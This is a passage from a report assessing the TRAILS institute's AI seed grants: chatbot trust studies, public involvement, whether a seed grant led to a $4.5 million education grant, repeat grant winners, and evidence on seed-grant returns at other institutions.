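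The rise in trust could have been reasonable if the chatbot gave mostly good answers. A before-and-after comparison also makes it hard to separate the effect of looking for faults from the effect of using a helpful chatbot. But trust rose even among people who found problems, which suggests that a short testing session is a poor way for users to decide how much to rely on a system.

The same team published two related papers that both acknowledge TRAILS. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 US chatbot users and sorted them into three groups by their views on trust, risk and fairness. In the most confident group, 75% used chatbots more than once a week, compared with 41% in the most sceptical group. The survey cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them use them more.

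The other paper, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues' *On a Scale of 1 to 5, How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, questions the measurements this kind of research depends on. The team tested several questionnaires on 122 people. In a widely cited AI literacy questionnaire, answers were only weakly related for 47 of the 66 pairs of questions, even though the questions were supposed to measure connected skills. The trust questionnaire worked better, but the answers did not fall into the four aspects of trust its designers had intended. These problems matter to TRAILS because it needs a reliable way to measure trust before it can match trust to trustworthiness.

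No published results have turned up for the study of companies' warnings. An experiment unconnected to the seed project suggests that warnings may have little effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues ran an experiment with 508 people and found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how trustworthy they considered the chatbot. A specific warning about bias, rather than uncertainty, might work differently.

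In the third round, Aviv, Mazurek and Jan Tolsdorf, who led the chatbot studies, won another grant to build open-source software for testing language models. TRAILS says the software will let people and organisations check the properties that matter in their own setting. This is a sensible next step, since participants in the earlier studies often had reasonable concerns but did not know how to test for them. No published version of the software has been found.

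### Advice for institutions

Three of the projects aim to help institutions make better decisions about AI. Susan Ariel Aaronson and David Broniatowski of GW planned a searchable website of TRAILS research for policymakers. According to UMIACS, they would pick out papers with policy implications, summarise them and sort them by subject and possible use. They would then test whether policymakers found the prototype useful.

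Ryan Watkins, David Lippert and Zoe Szajnfarber of GW won a second-round grant for a planning guide and toolkit. Both are for teams of students and faculty with little background in computer science who build tools on large language models, such as a custom chatbot for a history course. TRAILS says the researchers will study how these teams work and adapt existing guidance, including NIST's, to their needs.

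Szajnfarber also won a third-round grant to compare AI governance with safety systems in more established fields. Many AI rules focus on the model or its data, while older industries often divide responsibility among several layers. In aviation, for example, separate rules cover aircraft design, maintenance, pilots and air traffic control. Szajnfarber plans to map several such systems and work out which risks each layer handles. TRAILS did not name the industries, and the choice could affect the conclusions a good deal, because developers can change an AI model and put it to new uses much faster than an airline can change its aircraft.

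### Having a say and being studied

TRAILS set out to bring the public into decisions about AI. Asking people questions for a study does that only if their answers can affect those decisions.

The clearest attempt to give people a say is a third-round project on AI literacy, led by Sheena Erete, Hawra Rabaan and Tamara Clegg of UMD and Afiya Fredericks of Morgan State. According to Morgan State University, young people, parents and educators will join a participatory design study to establish how communities define AI literacy and what they need to teach it. The participants could influence the goals of an education programme, not just test one that researchers had already designed. How much influence they have will depend on whether the researchers follow advice they disagree with.

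In another third-round project, four UMD researchers plan competitions in which members of the public look for faults, biases and safety problems in AI models. Participants might draw attention to problems that experts had missed. But the TRAILS announcement presents the events mainly as a source of data on how social settings and active involvement affect trust, and it includes no arrangement for AI developers to fix the problems participants find.

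The effort-aware fairness study shows how people can influence a system without having any real say in it. Nguyen and colleagues used participants' ratings to set how much weight the individual fairness measure gives to effort and to totals, but the participants did not choose the weights themselves. In the household audit, replacing equal weights with these lowered each model's score by only 0.01 and left the ranking unchanged.

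Participants in the chatbot studies chose which problems to look for, but had no control over the chatbot or the companies' policies. The planned juror experiments also treat people as subjects, which is appropriate for studying how jurors think. The auditing software could give users more power if they can choose their own tests and publish the results.

The fourth round funded another study of public involvement, this time in local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C. Joseph Dunne of GW and Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of UMD will examine how officials put general AI principles into practice and include the public in their decisions. TRAILS expects the work to produce practical guidance for cities and counties.

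## Did the seed grants lead to larger funding?

TRAILS expects its seed-funded teams to win larger outside grants, and it has publicly named one team that did. In July 2025 it credited a seed project on AI tools for teachers with leading to a $4.5 million grant from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation. But the work behind that grant, and the two foundations' connection with it, began at least two years before the seed project. The seed grant may still have helped, though no published evidence shows that it did. No source found for this report credits a TRAILS seed grant with larger funding for any other team.

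### The education project

The seed grant, awarded in the second round, went to Jing Liu and Wei Ai of UMD and to Martha James, Victoria Van Tassell, Valerie Riggs and Naja Mack of Morgan State. According to TRAILS, the team wanted to address gaps in schooling by race and ZIP code. They planned to take AI tools built to improve mathematics teaching and adapt them for vocal music, visual arts and physical education, because they thought a well-rounded education needs more than reading and mathematics.

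TRAILS did not name the tools, but its description fits M-Powering Teachers, which Liu had been building with Heather Hill of Harvard and Dora Demszky of Stanford. The software analyses a lesson transcript and gives the teacher feedback. According to Maryland Today's *How AI Support Could Add Up to Better Math Teaching*, it can count how often a teacher builds on a student's idea and identify whether the teacher's questions invite discussion or only a yes or no. Human observers usually visit a classroom once or twice a year, so software could give feedback much more often.

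Soon after the tool won a prize in 2022, Liu told Maryland Today that the team was already starting to apply it to language arts and that it could be useful in many subjects. Music and physical education may be harder, because the software analyzes what people say and much of those lessons is not speech. No publication from the seed project has turned up, so it is unclear how far the team got. The tool's web page, *M-Powering Teachers* from the Center for Educational Data Science and Innovation, describes feedback on mathematics lessons.

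### The $4.5 million grant

When it announced the third round, TRAILS said the education project "led to a series of additional grants, culminating in" the $4.5 million. The table lists the team's known funding in the order it was announced.

| Announced | Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Prize from the Learning Engineering Tools Competition | $250,000 | Develop M-Powering Teachers |
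| 2023 | UMD Grand Challenges grant | Not stated | Use M-Powering Teachers in school mathematics |
| September 2023 | NSF grant | $1.5 million, shared between universities | Assess the quality of mathematics lesson plans |
| September 2024 | TRAILS seed grant | $115,000–$150,000 | Adapt the tools to music, art and physical education |
| March 2025 | Gates and Walton Family foundations | $4.5 million | Build a dataset of mathematics lessons |

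Only the last of these grants came after the seed grant, and no others from the "series" have turned up. UMD's own account, Haroon's (2025) *UMD Researchers to Build AI Database to Improve Math Learning Outcomes*, dates the NSF award to 2024 and the seed grant to "around the same time". But Maryland Today's *$1.5M NSF Grant to Boost Middle School Math Learning With AI* (2023) reported an award of the same size and on the same subject on 14 September 2023. The project page, University of Maryland College of Information's *Integration of Computer-Assisted Methods and Human Interactions to Understand Lesson Plan Quality*, gives a start date of 1 July 2023. The seed grant cannot have led to the NSF award, which came before the deadline for the first TRAILS competition.

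TRAILS also put the education project in the wrong round, describing it as a first-round project from the autumn of 2024. The first round was in January 2024. This small error makes the institute's only example harder to check.

The $4.5 million project has a different aim from the seed project. Haroon describes a plan to record 300 fourth- to eighth-grade mathematics teachers over three years and collect lesson plans, surveys and test scores. Researchers and companies could then use the recordings to train and test AI tools for mathematics teaching. The plan does not cover music, art or physical education.

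The team is different too. Haroon names Liu, Ai, Hill and Demszky, but nobody from Morgan State, which supplied four of the six seed investigators. Liu, Hill and Demszky had already worked together on the 2022 prize. The University of Maryland College of Education's *College of Education Ed Policy Faculty Member Wins $250,000* lists the Gates and Walton Family foundations among the competition's sponsors. The team therefore had a connection to both foundations before TRAILS existed, though this doesn't prove that either followed Liu's work closely, since the competition had 30 winners and several other sponsors.

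A seed grant can still help a team that is already at work. This one could have paid a graduate student to improve the software, or helped the researchers show the foundations that they could work with teachers of other subjects. Broniatowski, who gave the example, may also have seen project reports that TRAILS has not published. If the team's proposal to the foundations relied on results from the seed project, TRAILS would have a good case that the seed grant helped bring in the larger funding.

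The timing makes a large effect less likely. UMD announced the $4.5 million less than six months after TRAILS announced the seed grant, and the foundations must have decided earlier still. By October 2025, UMD was crediting the Grand Challenges grant. Tucker (2025), in *AI Goes to School for Math-Instruction Study*, wrote that this grant had "initially supported" the project, and did not mention TRAILS. The evidence shows that two members of an established team received a seed grant shortly before that team won a much larger one, but not that the first grant led to the second.

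### Other teams

When it announced the fourth round in August 2026, TRAILS named no earlier project that had won larger outside funding. The stop-smoking team has planned a larger trial, but no source found so far credits the seed grant with bringing in outside money for it.

Other teams may also have won larger grants. A large grant can take a year or more from application to award, and researchers seldom say publicly which pilot project helped them get it. Third-round teams have had little time, but first-round teams have had almost three years, and TRAILS has good reason to publicise a success. The lack of a second example is therefore weak evidence that large follow-on grants have been rare.

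### Researchers who came back

Nine investigators have won seed grants in more than one round:

| Investigator | Rounds | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| David Broniatowski | 1, 2, 4 | Stop-smoking chatbot and a research website for policymakers; health misinformation and social media in crises; reactions to AI failures |
| Valerie Reyna | 2, 3, 4 | Health misinformation; jurors in copyright cases; reactions to AI failures |
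| Zoe Szajnfarber | 1, 2, 3 | Home robots; a toolkit for chatbot projects; AI governance and older industries |
| Adam Aviv and Michelle Mazurek | 1, 3 | Bias in chatbots; software for testing language models |
| Robert Brauneis | 1, 3 | Copying of artists' styles; jurors in copyright cases |
| Erica Gralla | 2, 3 | Social media in crises; language models in disaster recovery |
| Furong Huang | 1, 2 | Effort-aware fairness; self-driving cars |
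| Peng Wei | 2, 4 | Self-driving cars; drones |

Ten of the 17 projects funded after the first round included someone who had already held a seed grant. The share fell from four of five projects in the second round to four of seven in the third and two of five in the fourth. The education project was the only one in the second round with no previous seed grant holder.

One explanation is that TRAILS is supporting sustained lines of work. This fits Aviv and Mazurek best, because their testing software builds directly on earlier TRAILS research. Brauneis, Gralla and Wei each stayed in the same field but moved to a new question. Reyna's projects may be connected, though their subjects look unrelated. Both the juror experiments and the 2026 project with Broniatowski contrast overall meaning with detail, the latter in explanations of AI failures. Huang and Szajnfarber changed subject each time,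 so their grants are harder to explain this way.

Some researchers may instead keep returning to TRAILS because they cannot find money elsewhere. The announcements do not list what else the researchers have won, so repeat grants alone cannot confirm this. At least one team, the one behind Brauneis's first project, had several other funders and did not depend on TRAILS.

Repeat winners are also common in other internal grant schemes. *Results of a portfolio approach to intramural research funding* (Swaminathan, David and colleagues, 2020) covers grants that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made to its own researchers from 2010 to 2017. Excluding the smallest grants, 17% of winners received more than one. The figure for TRAILS is 19%, counting Ge Gao of UMD, who was on two projects in the first round. The TRAILS figure covers less than three years, compared with eight for the hospital,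 but it includes every team member.

Swaminathan and colleagues found that 44% of people who applied to the hospital more than once won a grant, compared with 18% of those who applied once. Some of the TRAILS researchers may also have won again because they kept applying. Sustained work seems a better explanation than dependence for most of the nine. But a team that continues its work with more TRAILS money has not yet met the institute's goal of outside funding.

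### Do seed grants work elsewhere?

Universities often judge seed grants by dividing the outside money that teams later win by the cost of the grants. *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects* reports that a medical research alliance in Georgia spent almost $14.6 million on 358 pilot grants, which led to follow-on grants worth more than $145 million, a return of about ten to one, but all of that money came from 82 of the pilot grants. At the University of Michigan, a $14 million scheme brought in $20 million, but only 15% of its projects contributed, according to the university's *MCubed program impact revealed* (2014).

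These ratios include later funding that the researchers would have won without the seed grant. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* compared winners of a Harvard training award, which is larger in scope than a seed grant, with unsuccessful applicants. Of the 65 winners, 47 (72%) later received funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, compared with 58% of the 180 unsuccessful applicants. At that lower rate, about 38 of the winners would still have received NIH funding, so about nine of the 47 successes can be attributed to the award.

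Even nine could be too many, because reviewers try to pick the applicants most likely to succeed. The clearest evidence comes from a small foundation in Manitoba, Canada, which gives new health researchers up to C$35,000 for one year. *An output evaluation of a health research foundation’s enhanced grant review process* (Hammond, Lê and colleagues, 2017) compared 88 researchers the foundation funded between 2008 and 2012 with 30 it turned down. By mid-2014, 34 of the funded researchers (39%) had won a grant from Canada's national research agencies as the lead investigator, compared with four of the others (13%). The funded researchers won an average of C$215,432 each, about 25 times as much as the unfunded ones.

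The foundation spent C$1.9 million, and its researchers later won almost C$19 million as lead investigators. Hammond and colleagues calculate a return of 8.9 times the investment, after subtracting its cost. The return rises to 34 times when they include the full value of grants on which the researchers were only collaborators.

But the foundation's reviewers had scored each proposal out of 20, and the scores suggest that much of the gap existed before the grants were awarded. Among funded researchers who scored 14 or more, 32 of 76 (42%) later won a national grant as lead investigator. Only 2 of the 12 funded researchers with lower scores (17%) did, which is close to the 13% for people who weren't funded. The money may have had an effect that the study could not detect in such a small group. Still, the results are better evidence that the reviewers could spot promising researchers than that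 the grants made them successful. Hammond and colleagues mainly set out to test the reviewers' judgement.

A fairer test compares people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar. Thijs Bol of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues did this for a major early-career award. The Scientist's *Study* reports that those who just missed out won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who just succeeded. This was partly because they applied for less. Winning can therefore lead to more funding, perhaps by encouraging people to keep trying, but a small seed grant may not have the same effect as a prestigious award.

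More funding also does not always lead to more research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared winners of a British award with similar applicants who did not get it. The winners later had much higher research income, but there was no significant difference in the two groups' publications or citations. Follow-on funding is a reasonable measure of whether a project survives, but a poor measure of what it found.

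A ratio can easily mislead, as the TRAILS education project shows. Dividing $4.5 million by the seed grant gives a return of between 30 and 39 to one. The organisers of the 2022 competition could divide the same $4.5 million by their $250,000 prize and report 18 to one, and UMD could make a similar claim for its Grand Challenges grant. Each would be taking full credit for the same money. Shared grants add to the problem, because UMD's part of the $1.5 million NSF award was $329,466.

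TRAILS could make a fairer comparison by tracking the later grants of everyone who applied, including those it turned down. With only five to eight awards in each round, it would need several years of data, and one very large grant could still distort the average. Even with 354 grants to study in the Brigham scheme, Swaminathan and colleagues report that poor data from grant winners and a few extreme results hindered the researchers' attempt to calculate a return on investment.
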